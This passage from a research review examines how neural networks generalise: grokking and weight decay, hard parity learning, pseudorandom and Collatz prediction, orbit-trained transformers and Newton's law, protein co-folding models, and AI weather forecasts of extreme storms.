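Larger tables make memorising slower. Song and Ye extended their formulas to larger primes and predicted that, above about 168, no size of network would consistently memorise first. The prediction was roughly right, with five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

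Training can also go on too long. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that learned to answer new cases and then lost the ability after about ten million steps on the same data.

### The disagreement over weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found that weight decay was the main influence on whether and when the change happened. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) gives a reason, using a model that can be solved exactly. Some changes to the weights leave every training answer the same and so don't affect the loss, which means that only weight decay moves the network in those directions.

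Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this into a formula for the delay, which is proportional to

(1/*ηλ*) × ln(‖*θ*ₘₑₘ‖²/‖*θ*ₚₒₛₜ‖²).

Here *η* is the learning rate, *λ* is the weight decay, and the two squared norms measure the size of the weights when the network has memorised and after it has found the rule. If weights shrink by 0.1% per step and the first squared norm is 20 times the second, the delay is on the order of 3,000 steps. In 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay and learning rate roughly as the formula implies. The formula applies only to a middle range of weight decay. With too little, the network hardly leaves its memorised state, and with too much it can't retain the rule.

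*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that delayed generalisation can happen without weight decay. In one of its examples, a learner has 400 training cases in two classes. Each case has one very small number whose sign gives the class, and 360 random numbers unrelated to the class. The learner quickly finds a combination of the random numbers that separates the training cases by class but doesn't fit them exactly. The remaining error slowly increases the learner's reliance on the informative number, until the learner classifies new cases correctly too. If the informative number is ten times smaller, this takes ten times as long.

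Weight decay can even prevent the change in this example. By Gning and Dohmatob's formula, any setting above about 0.00017 keeps the learner from reaching 95% on new cases, because it suppresses the weak signal along with the noise. But if there were more random numbers than training cases, the learner could fit the training data perfectly from noise. With no error left to correct and no weight decay, it would then stay near chance on new cases.

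Together, these results suggest that something has to keep changing a network after it gets its training cases right, either weight decay or a remaining error. Truong and colleagues' proof assumes weight decay, so the new result doesn't contradict it. But Gning and Dohmatob's example is much easier than modular addition in one important respect, because the learner is given the useful feature. They leave open whether their proof extends to networks that have to discover such features, as a network must to put numbers on a circle.

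The usual measure of weight size also may not be the right one. According to *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), penalising the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares also leads to grokking on modular addition, and the usual measure can rise while the network generalises.

### Whether language models do this

Most language models go through their training text only about once, whereas the networks in these experiments go through the same few thousand cases thousands of times. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argued that grokking has little practical relevance, since it occurs mostly on small artificial data sets and becomes less extreme as the data grow. Attempts to find the standard form of grokking in realistic settings had failed. The jump also looks more dramatic on a graph of accuracy than of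 loss.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a looser version of grokking in ten saved stages of the training of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. They also tested each stage on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge, after brief extra training in following instructions. Different texts reached a stable loss at different times, and test performance typically improved only later. The model had memorised many more texts by the time it improved at mathematics and programming than by the time it improved in the other subjects.

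Li and colleagues call this local grokking, but a low, stable loss isn't the same as memorising a table. As they acknowledge, a model can accurately predict a text it hasn't seen by combining things it learned from other texts. In their most striking graphs, accuracy on groups of test questions jumps long after the loss on similar training texts has levelled off. But they formed each group from questions that the model began to answer reliably at the same stage, so a jump was bound to appear.

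The evidence from inside the model is more informative. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a set of texts levelled off, different texts' routes through the experts became more alike. The model may have been replacing separate ways of handling each text with shared ones, although similar routes don't show what the experts compute.

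*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) compares seen and unseen cases more closely. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and separates the pairs whose key phrase appeared in the training text from those whose key phrase did not. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the model improved on the unseen phrases later than on the seen ones. This delay is closer to the original meaning of grokking, but the rules are fairly simple.

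The modular addition results show that gradient descent can replace a memorised table with a rule without new data, and that this can happen while the scores stay flat. But we can't expect the measured exponents and thresholds to hold for language models, and the theories all concern a network learning one task. A language model learns thousands of regularities at once, some from millions of examples and others from a handful. It could use a rule for common verbs while still relying on stored phrases for rare ones, and its average loss would fall smoothly even if each switch from memorising to a rule were abrupt.

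## When training fails to find structure that is there

Gradient descent eventually finds the rule for modular addition. On other problems it makes no progress, even though the rule is short and the network has enough units and layers to compute it. The clearest example is a version of parity in which only some bits count. The input is *n* random bits, and the answer is whether an unknown set of *k* of them contains an odd number of 1s. The learner has to work out which bits count from inputs paired with their answers.

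With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three and about 10 billion possible sets of ten. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right set of three, and 40 are usually enough for the right set of ten. Solving linear equations finds the set quickly, but gradient descent has much more trouble.

### Why a near miss earns nothing

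Suppose the correct answer is the parity of bits 3, 17 and 41, but a learner uses bits 3, 17 and 42. Its answer is right when bits 41 and 42 are equal and wrong when they differ, so it is right half the time. A learner with all three bits wrong is also right half the time. The parities of any two different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that has found most of the set does no better than guessing at random.

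Gradient descent relies on small changes to the weights affecting the loss. Here, almost every small change leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient gives almost no information about which bits matter.

The statistical-query model makes this exact. In this model, each query returns the average of some quantity over all inputs, possibly with a small error, and the learner has no access to individual examples. A gradient is an average of this kind. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that such a learner needs on the order of *n*ᵏ queries to find the set. Doubling the number of input bits therefore multiplies the number of queries by eight when *k* = 3 and by 1,024 when *k* = 10.

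Solving equations avoids this bound because it combines examples. The hardness theorem in Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) also assumes that the model processes each example separately. But solving equations fails if even a small share of the answers are wrong. Researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*ᵏ.

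Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, give a more general test for when training will fail. The test uses the squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the family that contains the target, averaged over all such pairs. For sets of ten among 50 bits, this average is about one in 10 billion, because two functions are correlated only if their sets are identical. When the average is this small, a network is very unlikely to start out computing anything that resembles the target. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent with a little added noise then fails in any feasible number of steps.

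They also trained a network on 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid, in which each square was black with probability one half. The network had to tell whether the number of black squares was odd. It learned to classify every training picture correctly and did no better than chance on new ones. But like Clark and Thornton's twelve rows, this training set was small enough to memorise.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

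Networks can find the bits that matter when there are only a few. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on rows of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which only two, three or four mattered. With a suitable step size, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew at close to the rate the statistical-query bound allows. In most cases the error stayed at chance for a long time and then fell abruptly.

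Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this isn't blind search ending in a lucky hit, though it looks like it. None of a million runs finished unusually early, as some would have if success depended on luck. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples also took about the same time.

Their explanation is easiest to follow if the bits are +1 and −1, so that the answer is the product of the *k* bits that count. Suppose a unit starts with equal weights and is active when most of its inputs are +1. The gradient for a bit's weight depends on how the unit's activity correlates with the answer multiplied by that bit. This is a product of *k* − 1 bits if the bit counts, because the bit cancels itself, and *k* + 1 bits if it doesn't. The unit's activity correlates slightly more strongly with the shorter product, so the gradient is slightly different for the weights of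 the bits that count.

This difference shrinks roughly as *n*^−(*k*−1)/2. With 50 bits, it is about 1/350 for *k* = 4 and 1/44,000,000 for *k* = 10. Ignoring constant factors, detecting it above the random variation between examples takes about 125,000 examples in the first case and 2 × 10¹⁵ in the second. Training therefore makes steady progress long before the loss falls, but for large sets the progress is far too slow to be useful.

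In these experiments, widening the network soon stopped saving training time, although more units would give a blind search more chances of finding a solution. On longer rows of bits, training time grew even faster than the small cases suggested.

The statistical-query bound shows that every algorithm fails on some set of bits, but not that any particular set is hard, so it doesn't explain why networks in practice fail even on the parity of the whole row. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) closes this gap for one simple kind of network, which has one hidden layer of standard units, starts from random weights, and trains by gradient descent with a little noise. Such a network can represent the parity of *k* bits, but the gradient is exponentially small in *k* for nearly all settings of the weights, so training amounts to a random walk.

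For a run of a million steps, the theorem covers only parities of about 250 bits or more, although networks fail in practice well below that size. It also depends on the standard starting weights and units. Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier work showing that a sufficiently contrived network can learn any parity by gradient descent, because its designer has built it so that training carries out the equation-solving method.

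### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy if the learner also gets running totals. If the parity depends on bits 3, 17 and 41, the totals are bit 3 by itself, then the parity of bits 3 and 17, then the parity of all three. Each total adds only one bit to the previous one, so the learner has at most 50 candidates to check at each step. For a set of ten bits, the learner checks at most 500 possibilities instead of 10 billion.

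A curriculum, which presents easier cases before or alongside harder ones, can provide such steps. In the parity experiments of *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), transformers needed about a million examples without a curriculum, but only about 200 when training gradually lengthened the problem or withdrew hints.

The network may not need the hints once it has learned. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, used rows of 25 bits, 12 of which determined the answer, and reversed a tenth of the answers at random. Direct training failed. When they gave the network 11 running totals as extra inputs and then removed them one at a time, it learned to answer from the 25 bits alone. Mixing examples with different numbers of hints from the start also worked, so removing the hints gradually wasn't essential.

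But a network may end up with a different rule when it loses its hints. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to add up 15 to 25 numbers modulo a small number. Models that wrote out every running total did well even on inputs sampled to favour certain sums. Many models that had learned to skip the totals were accurate on ordinary inputs but not on these, probably because they had switched to a shortcut.

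A network can also develop its own notation for the intermediate results. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model passes itself vectors instead of written totals, and each phase of training adds one more bit to the parity. This worked much better than a curriculum that only changed the data, though someone still had to choose the sequence of smaller parities.

Sometimes changing the inputs is enough for training to find the structure. Suppose that each of the 50 bits is 1 only 10% of the time, and that ten of them determine the answer. The answer is "odd" 45% of the time when an irrelevant bit is 1, but 57% of the time when a relevant bit is 1, so a learner can find the relevant set by checking the bits one by one. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) describes another uneven distribution that reveals which bits matter, and shows that a one-layer transformer can then learn the parity.

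### Predicting a pseudorandom generator

Parity is an extreme case because partial solutions to it are useless. The random number generators in ordinary software are a more practical test. They are weaker than cryptographic generators, but their designers still try to remove every visible pattern.

*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studies a family of pseudorandom number generators that includes the default in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Each generator stores a hidden number *s*. At every step, it replaces *s* with the remainder when *a* × *s* + *c* is divided by a modulus *m*. It then scrambles the binary digits of *s* and outputs only some of them, typically half.

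The transformers had to continue sequences whose values of *a* and *c* had not occurred in training. They succeeded, but needed about ½√*m* outputs of a sequence to predict the next one with 90% accuracy. That is 128 outputs for *m* = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for *m* = 2²², the largest modulus tested. For that modulus, the model had 52 million weights and the training set had 5.4 billion tokens.

NumPy's generator uses a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the trend continued that far, a model would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. A published attack needs only 64, although it has to know *a* and can take 20,000 processor hours. So the transformers found real structure without being given *a*, but they use the outputs far less efficiently than the attack does.

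Training itself became the obstacle at *m* = 2²⁰. After 75,000 steps from random weights, a model had reached only 4% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Starting from weights already trained on *m* = 2¹⁸ avoided this stall. Adding sequences from a smaller modulus helped further, even though they started at only 1% of the data and fell to zero by step 50,000. Without the pretrained weights, the added sequences only partly solved the problem. Using both, models passed 90% accuracy even at *m* = 2²².

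The pretrained weights probably help because they already contain a representation that works at every modulus. The models' first layer groups outputs by the runs of zeros in their binary form and ignores how far the digits have been rotated. A model that starts with this grouping can begin learning the rest immediately. The experiment doesn't show that a curriculum is necessary, since a longer run from random weights might also have succeeded, though the stalled run alone gave little reason to expect that.

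### The same arithmetic in 56 bases

How a problem is written can matter just as much. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) used the Collatz sequence, in which an even number *n* is followed by *n*/2 and an odd one by (3*n* + 1)/2. Given an odd number, their models had to predict the result of a "long step", which applies the odd rule until the number is even and then halves it until it is odd again. From 7, the sequence goes 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13, after three upward steps and one halving. From 13, it goes 20, 10, 5, so the answer is 5, after one upward step and two halvings.

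Charton and Narayanan trained 56 small transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in base 24. All the models learned in the same order and in sudden jumps. At each jump, a model became almost perfect on numbers with certain binary endings, while it still got nearly all the remaining numbers wrong:

| Accuracy | New binary endings | Upward steps + halvings |
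|---|---|---|
| 25% | 001 | 1 + 1 |
| 37% | 1011 | 2 + 1 |
| 55% | 1101, 00111 | 1 + 2, 3 + 1 |
| 71% | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 1 + 3, 2 + 2, 4 + 1 |

The binary ending determines how many upward steps and halvings there are. In base 24, the last digit gives the last three binary digits, since 24 is a multiple of 8. In base 3, even telling whether a number is odd requires adding up all its digits, which is itself a parity problem.

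The models had learned the arithmetic but lacked a way to tell when to stop. In over 90% of their errors, they did the right arithmetic with the wrong number of steps. For example, a model that had mastered only single halvings would in effect answer 10 for 13, instead of 5. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two.

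Even the best model had this problem. In base 24, it was never right when a number needed 11 or more upward steps. Only about one odd number in a thousand needs that many, so these failures hardly affected its score. The model had learned a long list of exact special cases, but not a loop that runs for as long as necessary.

The mix of training data also mattered. A quarter of all odd numbers need one upward step and one halving, and longer combinations are rarer. When Charton and Narayanan made every number of upward steps from 1 to 16 equally common, the base-24 model still reached 100%, but no odd-base model exceeded about 1%. The frequent easy cases had apparently served as a natural curriculum for models with an unhelpful encoding.

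Surprisingly, the odd-base models did worse when they had to report only the two step counts, without doing the arithmetic. They got stuck at 25% accuracy, always answering "1 and 1". Charton and Narayanan suggest that the models have trouble moving away from this answer because at least one of its two numbers is right 75% of the time. The full task has no such easy answer. If so, partial credit helps a model learn the rule only when the changes that earn more credit also bring it closer to the rule.

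### A failure that better training removed

Some obstacles disappear as training methods improve. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) made pictures containing three small shapes, each rotated and scaled at random. The task was to tell whether all three were the same shape. Nearly all the standard learning methods they tried stayed at chance, even with 80,000 examples. They then built a network in two parts and trained the first part to name the shape in each patch of the picture. With these hints, the network's error rate fell to 0.01%.

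Gülçehre and Bengio saw this as support for the idea that people, too, need guidance from others to learn abstract concepts, but their results were less clear-cut. Without hints, the two-part network still reached an error rate of 36% with 40,000 examples and 12.4% with 80,000.

Five years later, Ramapuram and Webb solved the task without hints in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018), using a generic network with 98.5% fewer weights. They used techniques that had since become common, including better-scaled starting weights, separate step sizes for different weights, and a method that keeps the signals between layers in a similar range. Even a copy of the 2013 network made some progress when trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data.

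Ramapuram and Webb then proposed a harder task, in which a picture contains eight symbols of four kinds and the network has to tell whether they can all be matched in pairs. After training on up to 100 million examples, ResNet-34, a standard image network, averaged 79%. A much smaller network, designed to add up evidence for each kind of symbol across the picture, reached 100%. They used their understanding of the task to design it, but didn't specify which symbols it should detect.

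Training can therefore fail for different reasons. Proofs show that the usual methods will keep failing on large parities, but the task with three shapes only needed better methods, and the generator at 2²⁰ needed a better starting point.

Besides sufficient size and training time, a network needs a path of partial successes that leads to the rule, an encoding that makes the useful features easy to compute, and data that contain enough of the easier cases. Ordinary data often provide these. Abbe and Sandon point out that the objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network is likely to respond to that pixel at least slightly, so training has a starting point. Text offers a similar path, starting with letter frequencies. But some important regularities may have no such path leading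 to them, and a large network could train for a very long time without finding them.

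## Whether accurate predictors of physical systems have found the laws

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and how its speed varies along the way. These rules were enough to predict where the planets would be. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the same ellipses from a force that pulls any two masses together and weakens with the square of the distance. The same force explains tides and falling apples. A network that accurately predicts planetary positions could be using Kepler's method, Newton's, or one that resembles neither.

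### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems (about 20 billion tokens). Each system had a sun and up to ten planets. The network received their positions at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and predicted the next positions.

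The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on systems outside its training data. Repeating the last position is also a reasonable guess, since planets don't move far in a week, but the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the correct force for 1% of the positions. They also scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which meant the network only had to work out the sun's direction and distance. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that used the true positions, velocities and masses to find the two most similar cases among the same 1% did well.

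A second test used 10,000 systems with one planet each, and the network had to predict only the strength of the force. A program then searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. It should have found *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. Instead, it found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When given the look-up method's predictions, the program found Newton's formula every time.

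The test shows that the network wasn't using Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but the five formulas are probably noise. All five describe the answers of one fine-tuned network, and if those answers follow no simple rule, a search for a short formula will return a different one for each sample.

The comparison was also a little unfair to the network. The planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, and a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network couldn't work out the masses from the positions. It had to infer them from two force values per system in the fine-tuning data, whereas the look-up method was given the masses. However, Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses can be worked out from the motion of both bodies, and the formula was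 still wrong (*m*₁/*e*ʳ).

They also gave three leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the values at the other positions were poor. Their training data certainly included Newton's law many times, so a model that can state a law may not be able to identify where it applies.

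### What a network falls back on

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's position, velocity and mass. To test more generally, Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on many small, made-up tasks and checks which cases the network treats alike when it has little data.

Imagine a walker who starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. The probe gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on some labelled sequences, and records its answers for others. Then it starts again with new labels. After many rounds, networks that generalise in different ways would produce these figures for the four sequences:

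| What the network goes by | Same position, same answer | Different positions, same answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position | 100% | 50% |
| The last move | 50% | 75% |
| Nothing (one answer for every sequence) | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing (a separate guess for each sequence) | 50% | 50% |

Even the ideal network gives different positions the same answer half the time, because their random labels match that often. The first column measures whether a network *respects* states, and the second whether it *distinguishes* them. Both measures are needed because a network that always gives the same answer respects states perfectly, and one that answers at random distinguishes them perfectly. Vafa and colleagues rescale the two measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

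Several kinds of network learned to predict the walker's next move. On a line with five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better on shorter lines.

On the board game Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with random weights did at least as well, scoring 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another kind of network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but kept the same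 set of legal moves, which is all that predicting legal moves requires.

The made-up tasks for orbits were simple functions of a planet's position, velocity and mass. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

It is less clear how much a low score matters. Other researchers have found a representation of the board inside Othello networks, so the information can be there even if a network doesn't use it when learning a new task. Training on Othello also helped with some new tasks. In predicting which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that started from random weights, even though the untrained one had better probe scores.

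Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores do better on such tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives almost the same sizes, but the signs are negative, so the higher-scoring networks did worse. Most of the negative correlation comes from one untrained network that distinguished boards almost perfectly because its answers were close to random. The probe shows what a network defaults to after a hundred examples, but these results don't show that probe scores predict how useful the network's knowledge will be.

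### Better coordinates and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the positions were encoded. Each of the 7,000 values was a separate token, so the network had to learn that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501. The networks that learned modular addition also had to learn the order of their tokens, but they had only 113 numbers.

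Liu and colleagues checked how well the trained network had recovered the order. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the network's internal representation of each token explained only 86% of the variation. In the network's internal map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

In smaller experiments on simple waves, the error in the map grew with the number of distinct values and shrank with the amount of data. According to a formula fitted to the results, an equally good map needs about 2.2 times as much data when the number of values doubles. Using 128 values instead of 7,000 helped far more than making the network's internal descriptions larger.

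Giving the network ordinary numbers avoids this problem but creates another. A small error in one predicted position feeds into the next prediction, and the simulated planet soon falls into the sun or flies off. Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions the network read during training, which taught it to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

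The improved network learned ellipses when it was given 100 past positions. A linear function of its internal values predicted the ellipse's dimensions and orientation almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, the force was predicted better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

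An example shows why two positions lead to the force. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 might be at (0.980, −0.199) and then at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). It is actually at (0.980, 0.199), which is 0.040 away in the direction of the sun's pull. At distance 2 the same gap is 0.010, a quarter as large. Once a network has learned to continue the line, it only has to learn the inverse-square pull.

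Liu and colleagues gave the network part of the law. They used a two-position window because they knew that a planet's next position depends only on where it is and how it is moving, which is a large part of Newton's mechanics. They didn't tell the network how the pull of gravity varies with distance, and it learned that from the data. The smooth coordinates and noisy inputs aren't specific to gravity and would help with almost anything that moves.

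Their version of the problem was also easier. All their planets orbited the same star, so the pull depended only on the planet's position, while Vafa and colleagues' network had to infer a different mass for each star. And they looked for the force inside the network but didn't run the inductive bias probe, which matters because a network can represent a force accurately without using it when it learns another task.

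### Whether the orbits called for Newton

In both studies, the planets don't pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's laws are exact for such data, so a network that used Newton's law couldn't achieve a lower loss than one that used Kepler's.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the network that fitted ellipses predicted better because it used a hundred positions, enough to average out noise, while the other network used only two. Training that rewards only accuracy would therefore favour Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-fitting network as "effectively memorizing the training distribution", which seems too harsh. An ellipse is a compact description that works for orbits the network has never seen, so it counts as deep structure by the definition used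 so far, although it doesn't also explain tides, as Newton's law of gravitation does.

Real planets pull on one another. Jupiter and Saturn pull each other off their ellipses over the centuries, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune from its effect on Uranus. Some of Vafa and colleagues' simulated planets were about as heavy as Jupiter, so including these pulls would have changed the data. A network would then have needed something closer to Newton's law to predict the orbits accurately over long periods.

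None of this fully explains the original network's poor force predictions for our own solar system, which required only the direction and distance of the sun. Kepler's account also uses both. Neither paper reports testing whether that network had learned ellipses, and with such a distorted map it may have learned something less tidy.

### Proteins with their binding sites removed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape with low energy. A network could predict the shape by learning how energy depends on shape, or by relying on the known shapes of related proteins. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's structure predictor, had learned an approximate energy function. When they withheld the related sequences it normally uses and gave it candidate shapes for a protein, its confidence scores ranked the candidates accurately. In their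 view, AlphaFold needs the related sequences mainly to find where to look for a low-energy shape.

That is evidence of more than recall, but the candidates were for natural proteins. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried unnatural ones. They tested four newer systems, AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule attached to it. One test case was the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP, and used a physics simulation to estimate whether it would still bind:

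| Replacement | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four systems put ATP in the site |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four still put it there, in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0% | Two left it fully inside the site, and the others stayed close to it |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All four still put it in the site |

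The glycine result isn't clearly a mistake, since the simulation also found some binding, but the other two results are. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Results were similar for the protein MEK1, which was not in any of the systems' training data, except that RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed on it from the start.

Masters and colleagues then repeated the three changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. In more than half of the complexes it had predicted correctly, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in the same position after the binding site was disrupted. This also happened often among complexes with confidence scores above 80. In that group, 78% of predictions matched the real structure before the changes, and between 42% and 52% still put the molecule in that position afterwards.

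The systems did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which weakens its hold on the protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of the protein's pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group. Masters and colleagues count this as the right response, though in their own simulation the molecule was bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two.

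One likely reason for the failures is that the systems' inputs hardly changed. Most of these systems search a database for related sequences and known structures, and the search usually finds the same relatives after 11 amino acids are replaced. The training data may also have contributed, because they consist of complexes that did form and gave the systems little opportunity to learn what prevents a molecule from binding.

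For ordinary proteins, this does little harm. When told where the binding site is, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule correctly over 93% of the time, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a standard physics-based program. AlphaFold 3 captures less of the physics but predicts better, as long as the proteins resemble those in nature. The problem becomes serious when people design new proteins. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, published in June 2026, raises this concern after finding that the predicted shape of the protein itself can stay the same under mutations that should change it.

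### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The physics of weather is known, but weather is a harder test than a single planet's orbit because nobody can reduce it to a curve like an ellipse. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, a global weather model, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained it without the samples in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded a quarter of the data, including essentially all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other copies with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong storms kept.

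They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms, in which the pressure fell below 970. The copies that had seen strong storms forecast them fairly well. The forecasts from the copies that hadn't seen any barely went below 980. If a storm was already stronger than anything in their training data when the forecast began, these copies predicted that it would weaken. The usual accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem, because these copies were just as good as the other copies at forecasting ordinary weather and the paths of the strong storms, which depend mostly on the surrounding winds.

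A model that knew the relevant physics might have done better. In a mature cyclone, the pull of the low pressure at the centre roughly balances the outward tendency of the circling air and the effect of the earth's rotation:

*g* × (slope of the pressure surface) = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *V* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre, *g* is gravity and *f* depends on latitude. At 50 kilometres from the centre and 20 degrees from the equator, doubling the wind from 30 to 60 metres per second requires a slope almost four times as steep. This holds for storms of any strength. FourCastNet's forecasts broke the balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when it had trained on all the data. So the copy that forecast strong storms well had managed it without learning this relation properly. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that the missing balance explains why the other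 copies failed.

FourCastNet did, however, carry over some of what it learned about strong storms from one region to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model could still forecast some of the strong storms there. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as with the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help it forecast tropical ones, though they remained in every version of the training data and had equally low pressures. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, not from the heat that condensing water releases, as tropical storms do.

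Two of the same researchers, with new co-authors, examined a real case in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026). In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, nearly double the area's maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to translocation, their term for learning from similar, stronger storms in other places, rather than to extrapolation from weaker storms in the same place.

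To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered records that capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 millimetres, while its forecast of winds and pressures stayed accurate. This shows that the Dubai forecast depended on what GraphCast had learned about other places. The result is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered records were false. Even a model that had learned exactly how much rain a given flow of moist air produces would have forecast about 30 millimetres after training on those records. The 2025 experiment is more convincing evidence that it can't extrapolate, because it only left storms out.

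GraphCast also underestimated rainfall amounts that were within the range of its training data. That data included storms outside the tropics with up to 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms that produced more than 90. This is partly because these models tend to blur fine detail. Training penalises a forecast of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the rain was forecast and once where it fell, so it favours smoother forecasts with less extreme rainfall.

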